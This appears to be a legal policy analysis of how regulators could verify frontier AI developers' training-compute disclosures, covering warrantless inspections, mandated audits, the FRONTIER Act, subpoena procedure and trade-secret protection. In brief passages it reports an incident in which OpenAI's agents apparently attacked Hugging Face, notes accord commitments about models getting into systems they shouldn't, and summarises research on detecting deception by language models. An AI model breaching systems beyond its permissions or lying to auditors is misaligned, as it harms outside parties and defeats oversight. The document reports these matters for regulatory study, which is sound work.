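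*Dewey* relied on the mine safety law's detailed standards and fixed schedule of inspections instead of the age of the regulation, but AI regulation lacks those too. The nuclear industry has a federal licensing system, and government inspectors work at the plants. AI developers need no license to train a model, and no official has a statutory right to visit them. Their duties are mostly to publish documents, report incidents and disclose their owners to the state. These duties are closer to those of the hotels in *Patel* than to a mine operator's, although they apply to a small group of companies chosen for the risk they pose.

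The government also cannot easily claim that frontier AI is a new branch of a trade it has long supervised, as junkyards were in *Burger*. Frontier AI grew out of software and data processing, which US officials have never routinely inspected. Export controls on advanced chips come closest to a tradition of supervision, but they cover where chips go rather than what they compute.

The search may also be too loosely connected to the danger. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues in *Wheely* that the government must connect the two, and that detailed trip records are a poor way to fight driver fatigue. A developer could make the same argument about compute, since counting the operations used to train a model would not have kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face. The government's reply is that the count determines who must report such incidents and explain how they will prevent them, so a developer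 that hides its count escapes the whole scheme. That reply seems good enough, though counting operations is less directly connected to the danger than checking a mine for gas.

On balance, the operator currently has the better argument that frontier AI is not closely regulated. Even Scalia's test, which does not consider danger, would be difficult for the government to meet, because one state law is less than a year old and two others have not taken effect. That could change quickly if legislators added licenses and inspections, because *Dewey* and the trial ruling in *Wheely* both give weight to how thorough the regulation is.

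### Would a data center inspection meet *Burger*'s conditions?

Even if a court accepted that frontier AI was closely regulated, the inspection law would have to meet all three conditions. Whether it did would depend on what inspectors wanted to do.

| Check | Is it necessary to skip the warrant? | Could the program substitute for a warrant? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counting chips on site | Probably not | Yes, with a fixed schedule and a limited list of checks |
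| Reading logs on site | Doubtful | Yes, but the law would have to name the logs |
| Continuous power and activity readings | Probably, if the scheme depends on continuous data | Probably, if the law fixes what the meters record |

The first condition should be easy to meet. Thompson conceded that Maine had a substantial interest, and the Court in *Patel* was willing to assume that Los Angeles had one in accurate hotel registers. However, the interest has to support a regulatory scheme that the inspection serves. None of the three state laws requires a developer to state its training compute, so a legislature that wanted inspectors to check that figure should first require developers to state it.

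The second condition is a serious obstacle for a chip count because chips, like the building-code violations that the Court described in *Biswell*, are hard to conceal quickly. An operator can't move 100,000 of them while an inspector spends two days getting a warrant.

Logs are more like guns, but an unannounced visit would not protect them, because a developer can delete them remotely. A law requiring developers to keep the logs and deposit a digital fingerprint of each day's logs with the agency would protect them better. The fingerprint is a short code that anyone with the file can calculate. It changes if someone edits the file, and it reveals nothing about the contents.

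Unannounced visits are most useful for finding out what the chips are doing at that moment. Training programs regularly save checkpoints, so an operator with an hour's notice could pause a run, load a customer-service model and restart the training after the inspector left. Inspectors therefore have a real need to arrive unannounced, but after *Patel* it is hard to argue that they also need to arrive *without a warrant*, because the majority thought surprise warrants were practical even in a city with about 2,000 hotels.

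Continuous readings are different because an agency can't get a warrant every hour for every building. If a scheme needs an unbroken record, *Thompson* supports collecting it without a warrant. Suppose a law made every large AI cluster send the state hourly averages of its power use and chip activity for each hall. In the worked case, the developer says that training ended on day 23 of a 35-day rental. The agency would receive 840 hourly readings of each kind for each hall, and could see whether the chips kept working at the same level after day 23. By comparison, a lobster boat that kept moving for 35 days would send 50,400 positions.

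An operator would object that power readings expose research plans, since a rival could use them to tell when a company started and finished a large training run. But Thompson's complaint also described the placement of lobster traps as closely guarded trade secrets, and the challenge failed. A more practical problem is that power readings are a poor guide to utilization, so the state would still need the training log to settle a close case.

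The third condition depends mainly on how the law is drafted. The law could require two visits a year to each site, as the mine law did for quarries, with the same list of checks each time. In *Patel*, the Los Angeles ordinance failed this condition because police could inspect any hotel as often as they liked. The AI law would not have to restrict visits to office hours. The First Circuit has accepted that a time limit is unnecessary where it would defeat the inspection, as with trucks that run all night, and training runs also continue overnight.

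Telemetry needs one extra safeguard, a legal rule on when officials may open a particular company's readings. The parties in *Thompson* agreed that the search happened when the tracker recorded a position, but the Seventh Circuit, in the truck case, looked at when an official examines the data. On that view, metering every company in the same way is not enough without such a rule.

### Developers, cloud providers and landlords

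A court could decide that developers that train frontier models are closely regulated without deciding whether the companies that own the data centers are too, because the exception depends on the regulation each business accepted by entering its industry.

The government would have almost no chance of showing that a landlord leasing data halls to an AI developer, two banks and a hospital is closely regulated. The landlord is in the property business and follows the same fire, electrical and zoning codes as the owner of any other large building. In *Patel*, the Court found that kind of general regulation insufficient, and none of the three state AI laws applies to a company that only provides space. The banks and the hospital would have an even stronger objection if inspectors walked through their cages to reach the developer's.

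Cloud providers fall between the two. They know which customers rent 100,000 chips at a time, and a provider that builds a campus for one developer can't easily claim to be a bystander. But the state laws don't cover them either. A few years of the quarterly cluster reports that Commerce proposed in 2024 would have helped show that running a cluster was itself a supervised activity.

The exception would therefore work best against a developer that owns its data center and trains its own models there. If the developer rents, a legislature would have to regulate the cluster as well as the model. It could define the regulated business as operating connected computing power above a set threshold, so that ordinary landlords and small cloud companies would not be covered.

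### How a legislature could strengthen the case

A legislature can create the conditions that courts look for in a closely regulated industry, though simply declaring an industry closely regulated isn't enough. The most valuable step would be to require a license to train frontier models or operate very large clusters, with inspection as one of its terms. Licensees would then be more like the gun dealer in *Biswell*, who accepted inspections along with the license. Specific technical standards, such as rules for securing model weights or isolating agents during tests, would also help because inspectors would then be checking conditions inside the building, as mine inspectors do. The case for treating frontier AI as closely regulated would also improve with each year of regular inspections, even if the operators consented to all of them.

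Licensing is a heavy burden to impose just to avoid needing a warrant, though legislators might want it for other reasons. A state that only wants to check compute figures does not need it, and could instead follow the law in *Dewey*, which allowed unannounced inspections but kept inspectors from forcing their way in and sent any dispute to a judge. A data center law built like that, with penalties only after a court order or warrant, would give operators the review that *Patel* requires. It would survive whether or not a court thought AI was closely regulated, and the agency would lose a few days when an operator refused.

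A telemetry law is harder to protect in this way because the readings are continuous, so there is no single demand for a judge to review. The judge in *Wheely* thought it was enough that the company could challenge the reporting rules in state court before facing a penalty. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce responds that such a hearing is meaningless when the regulation itself requires every record forever. A legislature could meet much of that objection by letting each operator contest the number of meters, the measurements and the reporting interval before installation. It could also rely on *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), in which the Supreme Court upheld rules that required banks to report large cash transactions without a warrant. The Court found it enough that the reports were limited and relevant to a legitimate purpose, so it did not need to find that banking was closely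 regulated. A short list of hourly power readings could plausibly meet the same standard.

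## Can an outside audit required by law do the checking?

An outside audit could check a compute disclosure well, but no US law requires an auditor to do this. Illinois will require yearly audits of large frontier developers from 2028, and a bill in Congress would add federal ones. Both would test whether a developer follows its safety framework, so an auditor could meet the legal requirements without counting any operations. A short extra clause could require the auditor to check the compute disclosure too. Auditors would have an advantage over officials because a cloud provider can legally give them a customer's chip-hours. The main weakness is that the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The constitutional problems look manageable if a judge can review a refusal before fines build up and a public agency makes the decisions that have legal effect.

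### What Illinois will require from 2028

Under the Illinois act, a large frontier developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The text that the Illinois General Assembly passed limits the audit to one section, which covers the safety framework, transparency reports, summaries of internal risk assessments and false statements. Registration and incident reporting are in other sections, so the auditor doesn't have to examine them. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit more broadly, as covering the act's obligations in general.

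The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. The auditor and the company it audits may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

The developer must give the auditor all "materials" the audit reasonably requires, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The act doesn't mention access to staff, computer systems or data centers. The developer can require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises, and can restrict copying and note-taking.

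The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. It must also describe the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed.

Only the developer is sure to get the full report. Within 30 days, it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. If either office asks for access, the developer only has to show the redacted version. The developer can redact trade secrets, which may well include compute figures. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute as an example of commercially sensitive information that the company can't share publicly.

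The state might get the full report another way, most obviously by subpoenaing the auditor. The act exempts any unredacted audit report or auditor's work papers the state holds from public-records requests, so legislators evidently thought the state might obtain some. In *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court let the tax authorities have an accounting firm's work papers about a client. It refused to create a privilege for them, partly because an independent auditor is supposed to be a "public watchdog". But Illinois's attorney general has weak powers to investigate violations of the AI act, and an auditor who wasn't allowed to take notes may have little to hand over.

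### What the FRONTIER Act would add

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23, 2026 with five cosponsors from both parties. The House referred it to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action by early September.

The U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the state laws. It sorts frontier developers by revenue and AI development spending over the previous three years. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion.

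Under section 4(c), every large developer would have to hire an auditor each year to check whether it complies with its published framework. Much of the wording matches Illinois's, but this bill would also give the auditor access to records, personnel and systems. The auditor could therefore question engineers and search the software that assigns work to chips. The bill is inconsistent about who sees the full report. One clause lets officials see only a redacted copy on request, but another requires a developer that redacts a publication to send the unredacted version to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official who would run the scheme.

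Section 5 would also require very large developers to retain an "independent verification organization". The Under Secretary would license these verifiers, who would judge whether a developer's framework and safety practices are good enough. They would report at least every six months, to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, and disclose any material limits on their access. The developer and the verifier would have to keep the supporting materials for five years and show them unredacted to the Under Secretary or the US attorney general on request.

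The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example to reproduce an earlier finding or to follow up a safety incident.

| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act, annual audit | FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who must hire one | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers, on the bill's definition | Very large frontier developers |
| Main question | Has the developer followed the act's framework and transparency rules? | Has it followed its own framework? | Are its framework and safety practices adequate? |
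| Access | Materials | Materials, records, personnel and systems | The same, unredacted |
| What government receives | Redacted report | Redacted report, and probably the full one | Full report, and supporting materials on request |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million a day | $1 million a day |
| Compute figure | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

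None of the bill's nine sections lets officials issue subpoenas or enter a building. The closest power is the right to see a verifier's supporting materials, but it covers only what the verifier collected about a very large developer. To investigate a company that denied crossing the threshold, Commerce would have to rely on another law, such as the Defense Production Act.

The bill would also stop states from imposing their own transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on AI developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois acts as targets. State attorneys general would keep their general investigative powers, but would lose the state-law duties on developers that now give them a reason to ask about compute. They could opt in to receive the federal reports and sue for the federal penalties.

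### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors before any law requires it. The six companies, which signed a White House accord on AI, agreed on December 3, 2026 to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by December 31, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

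Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor, which calls the accord "nonbinding". A company that limited its auditor's access would therefore break a promise without breaking the law. The commitments also cover how models behave, such as whether they get into systems they shouldn't, not how much compute went into them.

### Would any of these audits catch a false compute figure?

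Suppose the developer in the worked case is already a large frontier developer because of an earlier model. It tells its Illinois auditor that the new model took 8 × 10^25 operations to train and therefore needs no transparency report. The true figure is 1.2 × 10^26.

A careful auditor would catch this, because it needs a correct list of the developer's frontier models to confirm that the developer has published every transparency report it owes. The auditor could therefore argue that the training logs are materials the audit reasonably requires. But the act doesn't require the auditor to test the list, so a less careful one could accept it, check the documents for each model on it, and report substantial compliance.

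None of these audits would catch a company that has never admitted to crossing the threshold, because that company wouldn't hire an auditor. The FRONTIER Act has the same gap, since it defines large and very large developers as frontier developers. The Under Secretary could probably make verifiers count operations, using the bill's power to set minimum requirements for assessments. But that would apply only to the very largest companies, most of which have already crossed the threshold.

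A legislature could close both gaps with a clause along these lines:

1. A company that spent more than $50 million on AI chips or cloud computing in any of the past three years shall hire an auditor each year, whether or not it considers itself a frontier developer.
2. The auditor shall determine how many operations the company used to train each of its models, under the agency's counting rules, and whether each total exceeds 10^26.
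3. The auditor shall compare the company's logs and checkpoints with records from its cloud providers, chip suppliers and utilities, and shall not rely mainly on statements by management.
4. The auditor shall report how many chip-hours it could not match to a verified use.
5. The auditor shall send its report to the agency and the company at the same time. The company may not redact the totals, their margins of error or the unexplained chip-hours from the agency's copy.

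Item 1 depends on spending because a company's accounts already show it. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million with 16-bit numbers or $70 million with 8-bit numbers, so a $50 million limit leaves some margin. That limit would also cover companies that use their chips only to serve customers, but the agency could let them file a simpler report. Item 2 should exempt models that are plainly too small to matter. Otherwise, the auditor would spend months on experiments.

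Item 3 relies on a gap in the Stored Communications Act. The Act largely stops cloud providers from disclosing a developer's chip-hours to a civil agency, but it lets them disclose records other than content to anyone who isn't a government entity. A private auditor can therefore ask the provider for the exact number of chip-hours. The provider would probably want the developer's consent first, and the audit statute could require the developer to give it.

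The auditor could examine a sample of jobs instead of every one. At the company with 200,000 H100s in the compute accounting example, a hidden run of 10^26 operations would need about 16% of a quarter's chip-hours. If the auditor picks 20 chip-hours at random and examines the job that each belongs to, the chance of picking at least one from the hidden run is about 97%. Splitting the run into hundreds of small jobs wouldn't lower that chance, because it depends on the run's total chip-hours. Financial auditors use the same method when they sample individual dollars instead of invoices.

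Sampling jobs from the log works only if the log is complete and the auditor can recognize a disguised job. A sample can't include a job that someone has deleted, so the auditor should first check the log's total against the provider's bills. For each sampled job, the auditor should then look at the code and telemetry as well as the label.

### How much access is enough?

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how an auditor's resources affect its results. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of a model's internals each could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was. (They call the auditor's size "compute", which here has nothing to do with how much computing went into training the audited model.)

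The most useful resource depended on the task:

- To estimate whether a model treated two groups differently, more queries and a larger auditor helped more than access to the internals.
- To detect a developer that passed off a model's answer to one question as its answer to another, access to the internals was decisive.
- To detect lies by four large language models, a first look at the internals mattered a lot, and deeper access added little.

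Goyal and colleagues conclude that a company and its auditor can sometimes trade one resource for another, for example by allowing more queries instead of deeper access. This is much less useful in a compute audit, because no number of queries would reveal how many tokens a model was trained on, so the auditor needs the logs. The paper mentions logs as a resource that researchers could test in the same way, but doesn't test them. Its result on deception is the most relevant here, because it suggests that outside testing is a poor defense against a company that falsifies its evidence. However, that result came from experiments on small classifiers, which only loosely resemble an audit of training records.

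The outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident shows how limited investigators' access can be when no law requires it. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could answer only seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information from their report.

Access has since improved at some companies. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, the nonprofit that reported on the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access in September, and two months later the company signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements and thinks they may well satisfy the White House accord, but argues that they fall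 short of Altman's promise. If so, a company could meet its commitment to the government while giving less access than its chief executive had promised, which isn't very reassuring for an agency.

### The fight over what auditors can publish

An auditor with excellent access may still be unable to disclose what it finds. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish. A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence".

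The companies have reason to worry that an evaluator who works inside one laboratory could take its methods to a rival. According to Reuters, the two sides discussed having company employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators from working inside two laboratories at once. But a person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

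The dispute should be easier to settle for compute. The public may not need to know that a model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train, though rivals would like to know. The agency does need the figure but can keep it confidential. Auditors could publish only whether each model is above or below the threshold, which would tell rivals very little.

### Can the developer pay for its own audit?

US securities law has required public companies to pay for independent audits since the 1930s, with mixed results. Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, approved its accounts until shortly before the company collapsed in 2001. Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services in 2000, so Andersen would have lost both sources of income if it had lost Enron as a client.

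Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It stopped auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and put independent directors in charge of hiring auditors. It also created a board that inspects auditors' work. In 2023 the board's staff concluded that auditors had signed off without enough evidence in 46% of the audits the staff reviewed. The staff choose many audits because they look risky, and a badly supported audit doesn't mean that the accounts were false. But auditors fell short even though financial auditing has had detailed standards for decades, and nobody has yet written comparable standards for counting training operations.

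The privacy assessments that the FTC orders are closer to an AI audit. The FTC often settles a privacy case by making the company hire an outside assessor to review its privacy practices every two years for 20 years. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 and hired the accounting firm PwC. PwC's assessment for February 2015 to February 2017 found that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively, although Facebook had learned in December 2015 that an app developer had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy.

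The FTC's stricter 2019 order lets it approve or remove Facebook's assessor. The assessor must gather and test evidence independently and can't rely primarily on what management says. Item 3 of the clause above copies that rule, because a compute auditor who accepts management's list of models would make the same kind of mistake.

The best evidence that how auditors are paid affects what they report comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, whose results the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard. Because the experiment made these changes together,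 it doesn't show how much of the effect came from payment alone.

Illinois has adopted little of this. It bars auditors from charging fees that depend on the result or having financial interests, but the developer chooses the auditor and can replace it the next year. Nobody licenses the auditors or inspects their work. It is also unclear whether a large commercial relationship counts as a financial interest. Accenture, for example, is one of Anthropic's outside evaluators and also partners with it to bring its models to business customers.

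The FRONTIER Act is stronger on this point. Verifiers would have to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the AI industry, and the Under Secretary would have to revoke the license of any verifier that lost its independence. But the developer would still choose and pay the verifier. The bill would also protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. Investors can sue financial auditors for careless work, which gives those auditors one reason to be careful.

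Auditors have a commercial interest in rules. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by a commercial auditor, argues that a credible market would protect firms that do the work properly from cheaper ones that don't. An agency could get most of the benefit by assigning auditors from an approved list and paying them from fees like those Illinois and New York will charge large developers.

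Finding enough qualified auditors may be harder than ensuring their independence. METR is working inside Anthropic and is also one of OpenAI's four assessors. If companies insisted that an evaluator work inside only one laboratory at a time, the small pool would shrink further. The FRONTIER Act seems written to allow for a shortage, because the duty to retain a verifier would begin only a year after the Under Secretary licensed one able to take on a client. A legislature could draw on a wider group for compute audits, though, because an engineer who has run large clusters could do most of the work without knowing how to test a model for dangerous abilities.

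### Does the auditor act for the government?

The Fourth Amendment restricts a private auditor only if the auditor acts as the government's agent. An Illinois auditor probably doesn't, because the state requires the audit but doesn't choose the auditor, direct the work or automatically receive the full results. In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), the Supreme Court held that private nursing homes weren't acting for the state when they decided to transfer patients, even though the state regulated them heavily and paid most patients' bills.

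A licensed verifier under the FRONTIER Act would come much closer to conducting a government search. In *Skinner*, the Court treated private railroads' drug tests as government searches partly because federal rules had removed legal obstacles to testing and the government wanted access to the results. The Under Secretary would license the verifiers, receive their full reports, and could demand their supporting materials. If the Under Secretary also ordered an extra assessment to find out whether a developer had lied, a court would have good reason to call that a government search.

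That wouldn't make the assessment illegal. The developer would have the same protection for its records as it has against a subpoena, and a request for training logs from named dates should easily meet that standard. Physical entry is harder, because officials generally need a warrant to enter a locked data hall and can't avoid that rule by sending a private firm. A compute audit mostly doesn't require entry. If the auditor needs to count chips and the developer refuses, the agency can apply for a warrant and bring the auditor along as its technical expert.

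Interviews raise a separate problem under the Fifth Amendment. In a 2019 fraud case, *United States v. Connolly*, a federal judge found that the government had outsourced its investigation of Deutsche Bank to the bank's own lawyers. Because an employee had to answer the lawyers' questions or lose his job, the government had compelled his statement. Prosecutors generally can't use a compelled statement against the person who made it. If a developer's engineers must talk to a verifier or be fired, prosecutors might not be able to use an engineer's confession to editing a training log against that engineer, though the agency could still use it against the company.

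### Can the government fine a developer for each day it refuses access?

The FRONTIER Act would allow a penalty of up to $1 million for each day that a developer withheld access. *Patel* requires a chance for neutral review before a penalty for refusing a search. Whether the Act meets that requirement depends on when the penalty counts as imposed.

The government would point out that it can't collect anything without suing, so a judge would hear the developer's objections before the developer paid. In *Thunder Basin Coal Co. v. Reich* (1994), a mining company faced fines of up to $5,000 a day for disobeying a safety regulator. The Supreme Court held that the company could be made to wait for judicial review, partly because the fines became payable only after that review.

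The developer would answer that the fines build up from the first day. If it refused access for 90 days while waiting for a ruling and then lost, it could owe $90 million. Since *Ex parte Young* (1908), the Supreme Court has recognized that penalties can be so heavy that they unconstitutionally deter a company from testing a law in court. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue could probably afford the fines, but the same daily maximum would apply to a large developer with $51 million in revenue, which might not survive them.

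The government has a respectable argument, but it doesn't need to rely on it. Congress could have the daily fines start only when a court orders access, or suspend them while a judge considers a good-faith objection. The bill already lets the attorney general ask for an injunction, so the government could ask a judge to order access first and seek penalties if the developer disobeyed. The Illinois law is less vulnerable to this objection, because its penalty for failing to have an audit is at most $1 million for a first violation, however long the refusal lasts, and only a court can impose it. The objection applies only if the auditor is a government agent, since *Patel* is about government searches.

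### How much power can a private auditor have?

The Constitution also limits how much power the government can hand to private companies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. Four years later, it upheld a revised coal law that let industry boards propose prices but left the decision to a public commission.

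The Court applied the same distinction in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission relies on a private company to estimate how much money a telephone subsidy program will need, and that estimate affects what carriers must pay. The Court upheld the arrangement 6 to 3 because the company only advises and the commission decides.

The law on private enforcement is less settled. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit held that Congress had given a private horse racing authority power to investigate, search and punish people in the sport without enough federal control. Other appeals courts had upheld the same law, and in 2025 the Supreme Court told the Fifth Circuit to reconsider in light of its decision in *Consumers' Research*.

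Having an auditor only count operations should be lawful under any of these rulings. The risk would come from a statute that gave the count automatic legal effect, for example by making a company a frontier developer as soon as its auditor reported more than 10^26 operations. The agency should instead treat the count as evidence, let the company dispute it, and decide for itself. The agency should also set the counting rules. If auditors could choose whether to include recomputation, two developers with identical training runs could fall on opposite sides of the threshold because they hired different firms.

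The FRONTIER Act mostly leaves decisions to the government. Verifiers would recommend changes and refer violations to prosecutors, but only the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model and only a court could impose the bill's civil penalties. State constitutions have their own rules on delegating power to private parties, and these may be stricter than the federal rule, so Illinois's courts could require more government control over auditors than the Supreme Court would.

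## What should a statute say so that these powers work and survive in court?

A verification statute should make companies keep certain compute records and let an agency demand them, first by letter and then by subpoena. It should let inspectors enter data centers with a warrant and delay every penalty until a judge has ruled. It must also limit what the agency does with the trade secrets it collects. Congress already wrote part of this procedure for cyberattacks in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). But CIRCIA mostly treats companies as victims, so several of its clauses would need to change for an agency checking whether a company told the truth.

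### The clauses

| Clause | What it should require | Problem it solves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Record-keeping | Companies log the chips, times, number format and token count of each large training job, and keep the logs and invoices | No state AI law requires anyone to keep these records |
| Preservation | A company stops routine deletion as soon as the agency sends it a notice | A subpoena dispute can last longer than the logs |
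| Written request | The agency explains its question, and the company answers within 14 days | Many wrong figures will be honest errors |
| Subpoena | The agency can demand records and sworn answers from developers, cloud providers, chip sellers and utilities | Three of these four have no duties under the state AI laws |
| Administrative warrant | A judge can let inspectors count chips and read named logs | Courts require a law that authorizes the inspection |
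| Review before penalty | Fines start only when a company disobeys a court order | *Patel* requires neutral review first |

Like the compute audit, the record-keeping duty should depend on what a company spends on chips and cloud computing, not on whether it admits to being a frontier developer. Each covered company should also report each year how many chips it used and how many operations each large model took, which would give the agency figures to check.

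In 2024, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which will enforce CIRCIA, proposed a rule in the Federal Register that is a useful example of a named list. It lists ten kinds of records that a company would have to keep after a cyberattack, such as firewall logs and messages from the attacker, but it doesn't require companies to create records they don't already have. That exemption is fair to the victim of an attack, but in a compute law it would reward a developer that switched off its token counter. A compute statute should therefore require companies to create the records as well as keep them.

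CISA proposed a two-year retention period because comparable rules mostly require two or three years and storage costs money. Two years is too short for compute records, because the legal compute total includes later training and a developer may keep training the same model for more than two years. The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, would require large developers to keep audit reports for as long as they deploy a frontier model, plus five years. The same period would suit training logs.

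Logs take up little space, but checkpoints are large. Suppose the model in the worked case has 2 trillion parameters in total. At 14 bytes per parameter, each checkpoint would take up 28 terabytes. Storing ten checkpoints for five years at $20 per terabyte per month would cost about $340,000, or 0.2% of the $168 million cost of renting the chips. Keeping a checkpoint from every hour of the run would cost 84 times as much. The statute should therefore require a small number of checkpoints at regular intervals.

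The statute also needs a rule for missing records. In *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery Co.* (1946), the Supreme Court held that when an employer had not kept proper records of working time, workers could prove their hours by reasonable inference, and the employer then had to offer better evidence. A compute statute could let the agency assume 40% utilization for any chip-hours that a company can't document. In the worked case that gives 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which the developer could rebut with reliable evidence of a lower figure. An assumption of 40% is closer to what outside estimators use than the 50% the agency might prefer, and it would be easier to defend in court.

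### What the cyberattack law provides

CIRCIA will require companies in critical industries to report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. If CISA thinks a company has failed to report, the law and the proposed rule set out these steps:

1. CISA must have a reason to believe that the company failed to report. The reason can come from news stories or from information the federal government already holds.
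2. CISA sends a written request that summarizes the facts, describes the information it wants and sets a deadline. The company can't appeal the request.
3. If CISA has no adequate answer after 72 hours, its director can issue a subpoena. The director can't delegate this power.
4. The company has seven days to ask the director to withdraw the subpoena.
5. If the company still doesn't comply, the director can refer the matter to the US attorney general, who can ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena. The court can punish a refusal as contempt.
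6. If the subpoenaed material suggests grounds for a prosecution or regulatory action, the director can give it to the attorney general or a federal regulator.

Nobody has tested this procedure, because the reporting duties begin only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for that rule. It sent the rule to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and the review was still pending on November 10, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026).

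The sequence is worth copying, because a company gets a chance to correct a mistake before lawyers become involved. But the law lacks powers that a compute investigation needs. CISA can't make routine checks, since it must first suspect a particular company. The Constitution doesn't require such suspicion for a subpoena, so a compute statute could let the agency send requests to companies selected by a neutral rule. CISA also can't enter premises, and it can subpoena only the company that should have reported, not that company's suppliers.

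The U.S. Code's *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government* confirms that CIRCIA, too, leaves the Stored Communications Act in force. If a compute statute did the same, the agency still couldn't subpoena a customer's chip-hours from a cloud provider. Congress could add an exception for chip-hours and power readings. A state can't change the federal act, but it could require developers to consent to the release of these records, as the judge in *Flagg* required Detroit to do.

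Two smaller changes would help in court. A compute statute should let a company take its objection to a subpoena straight to a judge. The director of CISA reviews objections to the director's own subpoenas, which isn't neutral. The statute should also say that contempt begins when a company disobeys the judge's order, because CIRCIA's wording could be read to punish the earlier refusal to comply with the subpoena.

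### Protecting trade secrets

The federal Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. The penalty is up to a year in prison and loss of their job. The act doesn't cover state employees, and it may not cover outside experts whom an agency hires, so a compute statute should apply the same penalty to both groups.

The statute should promise companies that the government will keep their commercial information private. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records, but Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a newspaper had asked how much each store received from the food stamp program. Lower courts had long allowed agencies to withhold such figures only if disclosure would cause substantial competitive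 harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test and held that information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do so. The Court didn't decide whether information can qualify without that promise.

Congress can also exempt records from FOIA directly. Since 2009, a new law that does this has had to cite section 552(b)(3), FOIA's paragraph on such exemptions. CIRCIA cites it and also overrides state public-records laws. The FRONTIER Act cites only section 552, which may not be enough, and its exemption covers material from licensed verifiers but not the annual audits. Exemption 4 would probably still protect most compute figures in those audits, but an explicit exemption would avoid a dispute. The older exemption in the U.S. Code's *Protection of voluntarily shared critical infrastructure information* (2024) wouldn't help, because it applies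 only to information that companies volunteer.

The Constitution's Takings Clause matters if the government discloses a company's trade secrets. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) concerned test data that a pesticide maker had given the Environmental Protection Agency. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that the government might owe compensation for disclosing data it had collected under a legal promise of confidentiality. The Court found no taking of data submitted after Congress changed the law to allow disclosure, because the company knew the terms when it applied for permission to sell its product.

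Publishing AI companies' trade secrets would be legally risky even if the statute warned them first. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court explained that Monsanto had received a valuable permit in exchange for its data, and that selling raisins is not a comparable government benefit. AI developers don't need a permit to train a model, so they have a stronger takings claim than Monsanto did. Confidential review by an agency probably isn't a taking, since the company can still keep its secret from rivals. The statute should therefore let the agency publish only whether a model is above or below the threshold.

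Officials can also read the most sensitive logs on the developer's premises. The FRONTIER Act would let developers require auditors to do the same. Officials could leave with only their calculations and a digital fingerprint of each file. A fingerprint can't restore a deleted log, so the developer should also leave a sealed copy with a court-approved custodian until the inquiry ends.

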